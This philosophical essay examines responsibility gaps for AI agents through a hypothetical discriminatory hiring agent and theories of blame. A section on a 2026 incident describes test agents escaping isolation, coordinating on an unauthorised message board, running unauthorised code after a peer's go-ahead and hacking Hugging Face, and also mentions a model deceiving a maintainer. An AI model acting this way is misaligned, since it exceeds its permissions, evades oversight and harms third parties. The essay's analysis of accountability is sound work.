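Responsibility does not require certainty about the outcome. Suppose a drug causes a stroke in one patient in a thousand. A doctor who knows this cannot tell which patient it will be, but she can still warn her patients and avoid prescribing the drug for trivial complaints. If she does neither, she is to blame when a patient has a stroke, because she knew enough to act differently.

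Defenders of the gap have a better reply: a "kind of harm" can be described as broadly as one likes. Anyone who uses a machine can foresee that something might go wrong, and if that were enough, users would be responsible for any harm their machines caused. The description has to be specific enough for someone to take precautions. Nobody at Herbert's company foresaw that the agent would rank applicants by commute, but they could have foreseen that it might disadvantage an ethnic group. That description is specific enough, because they could have compared invitation rates across ethnic groups before sending any rejections.

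How a general-purpose agent will fail is harder to predict in detail. The same system that ranks applicants can also write to them, delete their records or sign a contract with a recruitment firm. For some of its failures, the only accurate prediction may have been too vague to act on. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes that a responsibility gap may exist if nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Porter's (2021) thesis on who is responsible for harm from autonomous systems also treats unforeseen harms as the cases that lend the argument credibility.

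Responsibility can also be reduced without disappearing. The handbook chapter compares a soldier who kills a terror suspect with a pistol to one who orders a drone to fire. A manufacturing fault makes the drone misidentify its target, and it kills the wrong person. Both soldiers decided to kill, but most people would think the drone's user less responsible because the false information came from the drone. Sparrow raises a similar problem about fighter pilots who rely on a computer to tell friend from foe. Anyone who assumes that a person is either fully responsible or not responsible at all could easily mistake such cases for responsibility gaps.

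### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to stop in time for a pedestrian. We blame him anyway, because he could have decided not to drive. The handbook chapter gives a similar case, in which a driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She did not know she would have a seizure on this journey, but she knew the risk and chose to drive.

On this view, deploying an unpredictable system can itself be the fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that a properly trained commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission can be to blame if it kills civilians. The same goes for a car company manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour.

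The handbook chapter concludes from the epilepsy case that responsibility does not require control. The case seems to support only the weaker claim that responsibility does not require control at the time of the harm. The driver had no control during the seizure, but she had control when she got into the car, and tracing blame to that earlier choice still requires that she had control then. This is enough to answer Matthias, because the makers and operators he describes have little control over what the machine does but a great deal over whether to sell it or switch it on.

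The two sides draw different conclusions from the example of child soldiers. The handbook chapter says that most people would hold an officer responsible if a child he had armed killed civilians, and that there is no reason to treat someone who deploys an autonomous weapon differently. Sparrow uses the same example to argue that responsibility becomes problematic, since the officer does not control what the child does. Both could accept that the officer is to blame for sending a child into battle, but they differ on whether he is also to blame for the deaths.

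There are two good replies in defense of the responsibility gap. The first is that tracing responsibility to an earlier choice works only if that choice was wrong. The drunk driver should have taken a taxi. But Matthias also describes a system that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers, which seems right. A healthy patient who receives a false cancer diagnosis is harmed, but there may be no bad choice to trace the harm to. Requiring an expert to check each result would not help, because the system is meant for places that have no expert.

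This reply shows that nobody may be to blame for the false diagnosis, but it doesn't show that someone should be. If the clinic warned its patients about false alarms and arranged a second test where it could, the diagnosis looks more like the vehicle lost on Mars than like April's rejection. A responsibility gap requires a wrong that remains even after everyone has acted reasonably. Discrimination by a tool that everyone had good reason to trust is a plausible example.

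The other reply is that tracing may give the wrong amount of blame. Suppose two companies carelessly deploy the same hiring agent, and only one of them happens to receive an application from someone like April. They made the same bad choice, so they seem equally to blame. If so, the blame is for carelessness, and nobody bears extra blame for what happened to April. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck. It also arises when two people drive drunk and only one hits a pedestrian, so it gives no special reason to think that AI creates a gap.

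### Denying the gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He distinguishes accountability, answerability and attributability, and looks at what people do when they hold someone responsible in each sense. He thinks we can even hold AI systems to account by imposing sanctions and correcting their behaviour until it improves.

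This may work for the part of accountability that aims to improve behaviour. If the provider retrains the hiring agent after April complains, the next applicant benefits. But we can correct a system without thinking it deserves correction, as we do with a slow clock. Someone who believes in the gap can accept everything Tigard recommends and still say that nobody deserves blame for April's rejection.

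Another way to deny the gap is to say that someone is to blame but we don't know who. The handbook chapter gives the example of stepping in chewing gum on the pavement. Somebody is to blame for dropping it, but you will never find out who. In a responsibility gap, nobody is to blame, so no investigation could find a culprit.

Many apparent gaps may be like the chewing gum. Perhaps an engineer at the provider noticed the bias against Black women during testing and said nothing. April would then have someone to blame, though she might never learn who. Defenders can reply that in the cases Matthias has in mind, perfect records would show only that everyone behaved reasonably. That may be true, but an outsider without such records cannot tell a blameless company from one that kept quiet. A company that claims nobody is responsible should therefore have to show what it tested and what it knew.

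### Accepting a gap

Some philosophers accept that nobody is to blame in certain cases, and one suggestion is that someone could *take* responsibility instead. For example, we would think badly of a lorry driver who hit a child through no fault of his own and then walked away like any other passer-by. Kiener (2025) builds a theory on what he calls the Lorry Driver Paradox, a set of three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true. He resolves it with "strict moral answerability", which means roughly that a person can owe others an answer for a harm without having been at fault.

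Kiener also argues that taking responsibility could be a normative power, the ability to change people's rights or duties by an act such as a declaration. Patients use such a power when they consent to an operation, which gives the surgeon permission to perform it. Similarly, a manager at Herbert's company could announce before the agent starts work that she will answer for its decisions. If the agent rejected April unfairly, the manager would then owe her an explanation and perhaps an apology.

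This could help April, but only if someone volunteers. A declaration also cannot make the manager guilty of carelessness if she was careful, so it can close a gap in answerability more easily than one in culpability. A company might also press a junior employee to volunteer to take responsibility for decisions that only the directors could have changed.

Under strict liability, a legislature can require the deployer or provider to compensate people like April without proof of fault, even if neither volunteers. Matthias claims that a manufacturer who cannot predict a machine's behaviour cannot be morally responsible *or liable* for it. The claim about liability doesn't follow, since strict liability doesn't require foresight. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci still think that compensation schemes are not enough. A rich company can pay and carry on as before. The schemes also do nothing about reckless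 behaviour that causes no provable harm, and they leave open who should have behaved differently.

Others think society can tolerate some gaps. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller argued in 2016 that AI is like a bridge in this way. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and we accept this as long as engineers keep the risk as low as is technically feasible, both overall and for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that people have not yet agreed on what reasonable precautions for AI would be. They also worry that engineers would set the standard for themselves, even though the people at risk may judge it differently.

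People may not find a gap so easy to tolerate. In 2016, the philosopher John Danaher warned of a "retribution gap". When something terrible happens, people want to see someone punished, and they will still want this when a robot did it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note his concern that people may look for a scapegoat. Herbert would be an obvious choice, because his name is on April's rejection. Danaher's prediction is about human psychology, so it could be right even if Tigard is right that there is no real gap, because people would only have to *feel* that a culprit was missing.

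Danaher later argued that some gaps are welcome. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) concerns moral choices in which every option involves a serious loss, such as which of two patients should get a hospital's last ventilator. A doctor can persuade herself that the choice was not really tragic, delegate it to someone else, or make it and live with the psychological consequences. Delegating to a colleague only moves the burden to the colleague, but a machine would not suffer psychologically from the decision. Danaher therefore thinks autonomous machines allow a less burdensome form of delegation, provided that we accept some responsibility gaps as good.

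That is a reasonable case for sparing the doctor, but it doesn't excuse the hospital, which still chose the machine and may have chosen not to buy more ventilators. The argument also applies only to tragic choices. The company could have ranked April fairly without wronging anyone else, so the agent didn't spare Herbert a terrible burden.

The handbook chapter offers a broader reason not to worry. It argues that two purposes of holding people responsible, to prevent further harm and to affirm the victim's dignity, can sometimes be achieved without a culprit. A programmer can fix a faulty system, and a funeral can honour a dead soldier, even if nobody is to blame. Likewise, the company could correct the agent, admit that it treated April unfairly and reconsider her application. These steps would meet much of her complaint. But someone has to want to take them, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci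 point out that people have less reason to prevent harm if they can regularly avoid blame for it.

### An agent with published failure modes

Suppose the hiring agent is a 2026 product whose provider has published the failures found in testing. The provider warns in the documentation that the agent sometimes ranks people by criteria that correlate with ethnicity and sometimes deletes records to save time.

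These failures usually leave no culpability gap. The company could read the warning, audit the rankings and restrict the agent's permissions. If it did nothing and the agent ranked April by her commute, the people who approved the deployment would be to blame. Matthias and Sparrow can both accept much of this. Matthias notes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without properly advertising its dangers, and Sparrow says that responsibility shifts to those who deploy a system despite an acknowledged limitation.

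Publishing a fault does not clear the provider completely, though, because the provider should have fixed the fault if it could have done so easily. A warning that the agent "may behave unexpectedly" would shift very little blame to the company, because the company could not use it to decide what to check.

If the company took every sensible precaution and a listed failure happened anyway, nobody may be to blame. Whether that leaves a responsibility gap depends on whether it was reasonable to use the agent for hiring at all, given the remaining risk to applicants. A company that could have had Herbert rank the candidates himself will find its decision to use an agent harder to defend than the rural clinic would.

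A narrow culpability gap remains for failures that are not on the list and that neither the provider nor the company could reasonably have discovered. This gap shrinks as people learn more about how agents fail. For example, after the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had invented identities to deceive a software maintainer, companies could no longer plausibly call that kind of deception unforeseeable.

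The gap in answerability, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call moral accountability, remains in more cases. A list of failure modes describes what the agent tends to do, but April wants to know why it turned *her* down. The company can explain why it chose the agent and which precautions it took, but it may not be able to explain the ranking, and the agent's own account of its reasons could be false. If the employer were a government department, this would also be a public accountability gap.

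Publishing the list also does little for active responsibility unless someone reads it and has the time and authority to act on it. At Herbert's company, the purchasing team might file the list away, and Herbert, who could have stopped the rejections, might never learn that it exists. In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn (2025) likewise rejects the culpability gap but accepts gaps in accountability and active responsibility.

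## Decisions with many contributors

If the purchasing team files away the list of the hiring agent's known failures and Herbert never sees it, the team and Herbert each do only part of what leads to April's unfair treatment. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of assigning responsibility in such cases "the problem of many hands."

Thompson was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. He thought we should look at what each official did, knew and could have done. He found two common answers unsatisfactory. One is to blame the person at the top, but a minister may know nothing about a decision that junior officials made. The other is to blame the organisation as a whole, but this treats an official who objected the same as one who pushed the policy through.

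The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computing makes the problem worse. Large teams write most software, and they often include parts from other companies, so a fault can arise from the way two parts interact even if each works as its makers intended. She argued that accountability is also harder to achieve because programmers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of their software while refusing liability for the harm it does.

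The standard example is Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The 2020 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. One operator had become so used to the machine's cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. Any of these failings might have been harmless without the others, so it is hard to pick out one culprit. The case differs from a responsibility gap because many of the people involved could have acted differently and are candidates for blame.

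### Degrees of responsibility

The NESS test identifies several causes of April's rejection but does not rank them. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose a way to measure each contribution's degree of responsibility. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that contribution. If the contribution was not a cause, its degree is 0.

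Suppose Mr B wins an election 11–0. If one voter had switched, he would still have won. But if five voters had switched, the result would have been 6–5, and each of his remaining voters would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the actual vote is 6–5, each of the six winning voters is already decisive, so k is 0 and their degree is 1. The five losing voters have a degree of 0, because they did not cause the victory.

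The same calculation works for managers who approve a new hiring agent. Suppose three managers approve it.

- If each of them holds a veto, any one of them could have stopped it. Each has a degree of 1.
- If one approval is enough, two managers would have to change their minds before the third became decisive. Each has a degree of 1/3.

Each of the three managers with vetoes has a degree of responsibility of 1. These degrees add up to 3, so they are not shares of a fixed total. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the degree of responsibility "does not act like probability at all". A manager with a veto therefore can't use the formula to claim that she was only a third responsible because two others also signed.

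The managers who lacked a veto can make a similar claim, which shows the danger of treating the number as a measure of blame. The company could reduce each manager's degree to 1/10, without anyone taking more care, by having ten of them approve the agent when only one approval is needed.

A similar problem arises when Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown hers. Yet we would not think a burglar half as guilty because another burglar was on his way to the same house. According to *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Suzy's degree depends on which alternative situations the model allows, so the person who builds the model has some influence over it.

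Knowledge does not affect the degree of responsibility either. A doctor who gives a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure may have a degree of responsibility of 1 even if he did not know the drug was dangerous for such patients. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a degree of blame, which *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) defines as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the person believes. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

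Suppose a manager with a veto thinks there is a 10% chance that the hiring agent will discriminate. Her degree of blame for approving it is 0.1 × 1, or 0.1. If the test results she had should have convinced her that the chance was 60%, one could use that figure instead and get 0.6. Chockler and Halpern note that courts may care more about what someone should have known than about what they did know.

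Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions of responsibility and blame deliberately ignore intentions and alternative actions, and that both seem necessary for moral judgements. Under these definitions, Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but deciding whether he acted wrongly also requires considering what else he could have done.

The definitions also don't account for duty. Suppose one of the managers with a veto had to check the agent for discrimination, while another only had to check that it was within budget. Both have a degree of responsibility of 1. If they had the same suspicions about the agent, they also have the same degree of blame, but April has more reason to complain about the first manager. The formula is most useful for identifying who could have changed the outcome, which helps an investigator decide whom to question.

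### A panel that outvotes itself

Sometimes a group makes a decision that most of its members oppose. Suppose a panel of three may hire a candidate only if he is qualified for the job and eligible to work in the country. The panel votes on each requirement separately.

| Panel member | Qualified? | Eligible? | Would hire him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
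| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel finds, by two votes to one in each case, that the candidate is qualified and that he is eligible, so it hires him. Only A thinks it should, so the panel would have turned him down if it had voted directly on whether to hire him. This conflict is known as the discursive dilemma.

Suppose B was right that the candidate was not eligible, and the company has to pay a fine. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives all three members a degree of responsibility of 1, because each could have prevented the hiring by changing one vote. For B, that was his vote that the candidate was qualified. But he believed the candidate was qualified, so he could have prevented the hiring only by misreporting his opinion, and it would be absurd to blame him for the fine.

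Under a stricter definition, nobody is responsible for the hiring. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they could have guaranteed that it would not happen, whatever everyone else did. No member of the panel could have done that, because the other two could always have outvoted them on both requirements.

Since hardly anyone on such a panel can guarantee anything, other researchers use a weaker test. They ask whether a member failed to take the most effective action to prevent the outcome. Jiang and Naumov report that Braham and van Hees used this test in 2018 and proved that a procedure of this kind must be a dictatorship, in which one person determines the group's decision, if it has no responsibility gaps and no "fragmentation". Fragmentation means roughly that different people are responsible for different features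 of the outcome and nobody is responsible for all of it.

Fragmentation seems too small a drawback of the panel to justify letting Herbert decide alone again. If the company wants to know why it had to pay a fine, A and C can explain why they thought the candidate was eligible, and nobody has to answer for the whole decision. Whoever told the panel to vote on the requirements separately can also explain that choice, since it reversed the result.

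### Responsibility for a gap

Jiang and Naumov propose looking for someone who is responsible for the gap itself. They imagine two factories on a river, each with 20 kg of a pollutant, where 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. If the factories decide at the same time whether to dump it, neither can guarantee that the fish will live, so by the strict definition neither is responsible if the fish die.

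Responsibility is easier to assign if factory B decides after factory A and knows what A did. If A doesn't dump and B does, B is responsible, because B could have saved the fish. Jiang and Naumov compare this to a give-way sign, which determines who has to wait and therefore who is responsible for a crash.

If A dumps, however, there is still a gap. B can no longer save the fish, and A could not have guaranteed their survival, since B might have dumped anyway. But A could have prevented the gap by not dumping, because B would then have been responsible for any deaths. A therefore has second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for nobody being responsible for the deaths.

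With more factories, there can be higher orders of responsibility. Suppose a third factory, C, decides last, and A dumps its pollutant at the start. Nobody is responsible for the dead fish, and nobody is second-order responsible either, because B cannot undo what A did and A could not have kept B from creating a gap. A does have third-order responsibility. Jiang and Naumov prove that if the harm was avoidable and each agent acts once, in a known order, someone always has responsibility of some order no higher than the number of agents.

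They give a more everyday example, in which a member of a conference committee is responsible for failing to review a paper. If the chair never assigned the paper to anyone, the chair is second-order responsible for the missing review. If the chair fell ill and nobody appointed a replacement, there is a second-order gap. Similarly, if nobody at Herbert's company checked the hiring agent's rankings because nobody had that job, April could complain about the manager who should have assigned it.

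The main rival approach assigns blame to the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by cooperating. If A holds back and then B and C both dump, that group is B and C, and each can blame the other. Jiang and Naumov call this a "circle of blame". Their approach singles out B, who could have held back and left C solely responsible.

They also show that checking a procedure for gaps can be very hard. To rule out first-order gaps, one has to establish that for every harmful combination of choices, there is someone who had an option that would have prevented the harm for every later choice. This condition has three alternating layers of "for every" and "there is", and each further order adds two. Deciding whether responsibility up to order d is enough to close every gap is a Π₂d₊₁-complete problem, where 2d + 1 is the number of layers. Computer scientists know no quick general method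 for such problems. A panel of three is easy to check by hand, but a large company could not check every combination of choices its staff might make.

The strict definition of responsibility creates some of the gaps that higher-order responsibility then has to close. If A dumps its pollutant and B does not, A alone has killed the fish. Most people would hold A responsible, and Chockler and Halpern's formula gives A a degree of responsibility of 1. Under the strict definition, however, A is responsible only for the fact that no one is responsible for the fish's death, which seems odd.

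The theorem also treats anything that makes a choice, including software, as an agent. If the last agent to act is a machine, it may be the only one that could have prevented the harm. If only people and organisations can count as responsible, the theorem then no longer guarantees that anyone is, unless a person could also have ruled out the harm, for example by leaving the machine off.

### Responsibility without fault

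Contributions that are harmless on their own sometimes cause damage when combined. Suppose a recruiter shortens the application form, an engineer has the hiring agent fill in missing details from postcodes, and a manager brings the deadline forward. Each change is reasonable, but together they lead the agent to exclude applicants from April's neighbourhood.

Floridi calls such cases distributed moral actions, which are good or bad actions that arise from morally neutral interactions between people, machines or both. In 2016, he proposed holding everyone who causally contributed to such an action fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, though the default can be overridden. He modelled this "faultless responsibility" partly on strict liability and backpropagation, in which engineers use the error in a neural network's output to adjust the connections throughout the network. People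 who know in advance that they will share responsibility for a bad result have a reason to watch how their work combines with other people's.

The obvious objection is that this spreads responsibility to people who did nothing wrong. The recruiter could not have known what the engineer would do with a shorter form, so it would be unfair to blame her for the discrimination. Blaming her may not make her more careful either, because she controls only the form and has little to gain from taking care over it if she is equally responsible either way.

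The proposal is much more plausible for answerability than for blame. The company can fairly ask all three people to explain what they changed and help put it right, even if none of them was careless. This is close to what Kiener calls strict moral answerability. It does not follow that all three deserve a reprimand.

### A map of who is responsible for what

Porter and colleagues, by contrast, assign responsibility for particular parts of an incident. In their invented example, a crewless cargo ship loses its radio link just before its remote operator can steer it away from another vessel. The ship switches to autonomous mode, but its camera lenses are covered in salt because of poor maintenance. The software fails to classify the other vessel in time, the ships collide, and several sailors die.

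Porter and colleagues first map the causes, which include the lost connection, the dirty cameras, the software's failure and the manufacturer's earlier decision that the system was safe to install. They mark the software's omissions with a star to distinguish them from human ones. They then add duties to the map. The owner had to keep the cameras in working order, the sensor manufacturer had to allow for salt water, and the communications provider had to maintain the link.

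Liability may be divided differently. Tracing the software's failure to a person or company could be extremely complicated, so the sailors' families might prefer to sue over the cameras, which would be much easier.

The map also shows that some people are not morally responsible. The operator's failure to send a signal was a cause of the collision, but the operator could not control it once the link was down. The owner, by contrast, could probably have maintained the cameras better, and the manufacturer could have decided that the system was not yet safe. It is therefore more useful to ask who is responsible for the cameras, or for the decision to install the system, than to ask who is responsible for the accident.

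### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in isolated environments and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, agents got around the isolation, reached the internet and looked for material related to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

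Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises over six days to investigate the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately, used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July.

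According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of these agents described the attack as unethical and declined to join in. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but it did so after another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

Unlike 1,200 officials, the 1,200 agents ran on just two models, one of which was behind most of the attack. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It later found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. If 99 other agents would have done whatever a particular agent did, that agent's degree of responsibility would be only 1/100. But the people who made decisions about the model's training influenced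 hundreds of agents at once, so there are far fewer human decisions to examine than there were agents.

OpenAI's two accounts describe several human decisions and oversights that came before the attack:

- **The tests.** OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the main evaluation. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.
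- **Monitoring.** OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. It says that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.
- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident in July did not know about the board or understand its significance.
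- **27 June.** After an automated alert, staff traced suspicious activity to the evaluation. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **7 July.** Agents had overloaded an internal software service and caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

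The decision to restart the tests was probably decisive. If OpenAI had kept them switched off, this attack would not have happened, so Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the decision a degree of responsibility of 1. Whoever had the power to keep the tests off could have guaranteed that the attack did not happen, so they are also responsible under Jiang and Naumov's strict definition. It is less clear that stopping the evaluation on 27 June would have prevented the attack, because OpenAI might have fixed the flaws it knew about and started again, as it did in July.

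But the people behind the restart are not necessarily the most to blame. They had dealt with the weaknesses they knew of. Whether they were careless depends largely on whether they should have known what their colleagues had seen in May. If nobody had the job of passing such observations on, the managers who could have assigned it have a kind of second-order responsibility. OpenAI now plans to set clearer rules about which teams must respond to an incident, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were not clear enough.

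On Porter and colleagues' approach, a map of the incident might look like this:

| Who | For what | In which sense |
|---|---|---|
| The agents | Breaking into Hugging Face | Causal only |
| Staff on call on 27 June | Advising that the evaluation could continue | Answerability, and blame if they should have known better |
| Those who approved the restart | Resuming the tests on 7 July | Answerability, and blame if they should have known better |
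| Managers in charge of testing and security | Unmonitored tests and unclear powers to stop them | Role-responsibility, and perhaps blame |
| OpenAI as a company | The testing programme as a whole | Answerability, and possibly liability |
| Hugging Face | Flaws in its own software | Causal, with a duty to keep its systems secure |

The last row shows what is wrong with making full responsibility the default. The agents used flaws in Hugging Face's software, so Hugging Face contributed causally to the attack on itself. Under Floridi's proposal, the victim would start out as fully responsible as OpenAI and would need an exemption. It seems better for Hugging Face to fix the flaws and for OpenAI to answer for the attack.

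OpenAI answered for the incident as a company. It informed Hugging Face on 20 July and made its involvement public the next day (OpenAI, 2026). In August it wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in its response to early warnings had contributed. It referred to the people involved by their roles, such as "on-call response staff". Leaving out names protects junior employees, who could easily be made scapegoats, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether any senior person has had to explain why the tests ran without monitoring.

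The outside investigation was not designed to settle this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The web version by Wijk and colleagues gives a longer period, starting on 26 June, but still leaves out what the internal team saw in May. The investigation was also meant to study the agents' behaviour rather than managers' decisions. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader criticised OpenAI for imposing extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident, required by law if companies would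 not agree to it.

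## Why responsibility should stay traceable

After the Hugging Face attack, investigators could read the messages the agents had sent each other, but outsiders could not tell which managers had left the tests unmonitored. The messages are part of a causal trace, a record of which components and actions produced an outcome. Identifying the managers requires a responsibility trace, which shows who is responsible for each choice.

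### What a log leaves out

*Criteria for a theory of functional responsibility for AI as sociotechnical systems* (Di Stasio, Buda and Primiero, 2026) aims to make causal tracing precise enough to formalise. Its method divides a system of people and machines into functions, the roles its members play in producing an outcome, and follows how one member's output becomes another's input. An investigator can then find the level at which a fault arose. The method treats Herbert and a ranking algorithm alike because it does not require ascribing morality to either.

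The same paper quotes a much broader question from the philosopher Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs: who is responsible, in what way, for what, to whom, according to what norm and for whose sake? A log can help with "who" and "for what", although the "who" may turn out to be software. It contains nothing about the norm or about who is owed an answer.

Suppose the hiring agent's log is complete, down to every number calculated inside the model. The company could use it to reconstruct how April lost her chance of an interview, and would still have these questions left over:

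| What the agent did | The human choice behind it | Who could answer for that choice |
|---|---|---|
| Received an instruction to invite twenty applicants by Friday | To give it a number and a deadline but no rule about fairness | The manager who wrote the instruction |
| Looked up home addresses | To let it read that part of the database | Whoever set its permissions |
| Ranked applicants by commute | To release it without testing for such rankings | The provider's head of testing |
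| Sent 880 rejections | To let it write to applicants without a check | The director who approved its use |

The answers might be in meeting minutes, contracts and emails, or only in people's memories.

A company can also trace responsibility for a decision without fully tracing its causes. If nobody can explain why a model gave April a low score, the director who approved the model can still answer for using it. Schmitz and Bryson argue that officials can often check whether a system works without understanding its mechanism. For example, if software highlights the points on which two documents disagree, a person can read the documents and see whether it found the right ones. A model's opacity is therefore a poor excuse for not knowing who is in charge of it.

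### The argument for someone who can answer

Besides the claim that AI systems cannot answer for what they do, the argument for traceability needs the premise that somebody has a claim to an answer:

1. People whom a decision wrongs or seriously affects have a claim to an answer for it.
2. Answering means giving reasons for a choice, defending or withdrawing them when someone objects, and changing what happens next if the reasons were bad.
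3. Current AI systems cannot do all of this.
4. Therefore, it must be possible to find a person or organisation that can.

The first premise covers only some decisions. Nobody has a claim to an answer when a streaming service recommends a dull film.

The hiring agent can produce reasons on request and revise them when April objects, but this doesn't make the third premise false. Those reasons may not be the ones that produced the ranking. The agent also can't reopen her application unless the company lets it, and it can't commit the company to doing better next year. A future system that was fit to bear responsibility, of the kind List imagines, might make the premise false.

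The step to the conclusion also has a problem. If nobody could answer for an outcome, insisting that somebody must will not change that. The conclusion makes more sense as a duty on those who decide to use a system. They should not use it for decisions like April's until they have settled who will be able to answer for the results. People who deny that responsibility gaps exist can accept this duty too.

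*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) places moral responsibility unambiguously in human actors and institutions. That is probably right for today's systems, but "humans" is not a specific enough answer, because April would still not know where to send her letter.

People can want an answer for different reasons, and these support different kinds of trace.

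### Redress

April has a claim to have the unfair treatment put right. Only someone with power over the outcome, or with money to compensate her, can do that, and she has to find them to press her claim. If so, responsibility has to be traceable to a party that can act, whether or not that party is to blame.

The company can reconsider the applicant, the provider can correct the ranking for its other customers, and an insurer can pay her. If nobody settles in advance which party is responsible for what, each can refer her to the next, and she may give up before she reaches the right one.

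### Prevention and learning

The same harm is likely to happen again unless someone changes what led to it, and whoever could make that change needs to know about the harm. Suppose the provider retrains the hiring agent so that it no longer ranks people by commute. If the company leaves home addresses in the database, its next agent could use them in another way. The person who set the permissions needs to know what happened, and they would not learn that from a correction to the model.

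Traceable responsibility may also give people an incentive to be careful, if they take more care over choices they expect to answer for. Delegating to a machine could weaken that expectation, because the person who delegates does not have to spell out what the machine should do.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*. In their main task, participants saw the results of die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others had to delegate the reporting to software, through one of three interfaces:

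- With rules, they specified what the software should report for each roll.
- With training data, they chose which set of example reports the software would learn from, and the sets differed in honesty.
- With a goal, they set a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the numbers themselves. The share was about 75% when they specified rules and 12% to 16% when they set a goal. When they chose training data, the share was in between.

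People who cheated through the rules interface had to write down the lie, such as "report every one as a six", while those who turned the dial towards profit could leave the method to the machine. An instruction to invite twenty suitable applicants by Friday is conveniently vague in the same way, since nobody at Herbert's company had to write "exclude people from April's part of town".

The researchers also had people give instructions in ordinary language, and added a task about declaring income for tax. When told to cheat outright, human agents often refused, but the language models mostly complied. Those models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. Prohibiting the specific form of cheating reduced compliance more than general reminders to be ethical did.

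These experiments are good evidence that the form of delegation affects honesty, but weaker evidence that traceability does, because the researchers did not vary whether participants would have to explain themselves afterwards. Participants may also have taken the dial as a sign that profit was an acceptable goal. A more direct test of the argument from incentives would give everyone the same dial and tell half of them that they would later have to justify their setting to whoever lost money.

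### A claim to reasons

Mark Coeckelbergh's 2020 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* starts from the person affected by an action. He describes responsibility as a relation between the agent who acts and this "patient", who can demand reasons from the agent. In his view, explaining how a model works matters mainly because it helps the human agent meet this demand.

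This reason for traceability assumes that people are owed a justification for decisions about them, and that it has to come from someone who can take responsibility for it. It doesn't assume that the decision was harmful or even mistaken. April could reasonably ask why the company turned her down even if she later found a better job.

Medical decisions give the clearest examples. In the short discussion paper *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, Sim and Choo (2026) draw on their research into advance care planning, in which people record their wishes in case they later become unable to decide for themselves. Participants considered prototypes of AI agents that would represent them at that point, and wondered whether such an agent would make *their* decision or the *right* decision.

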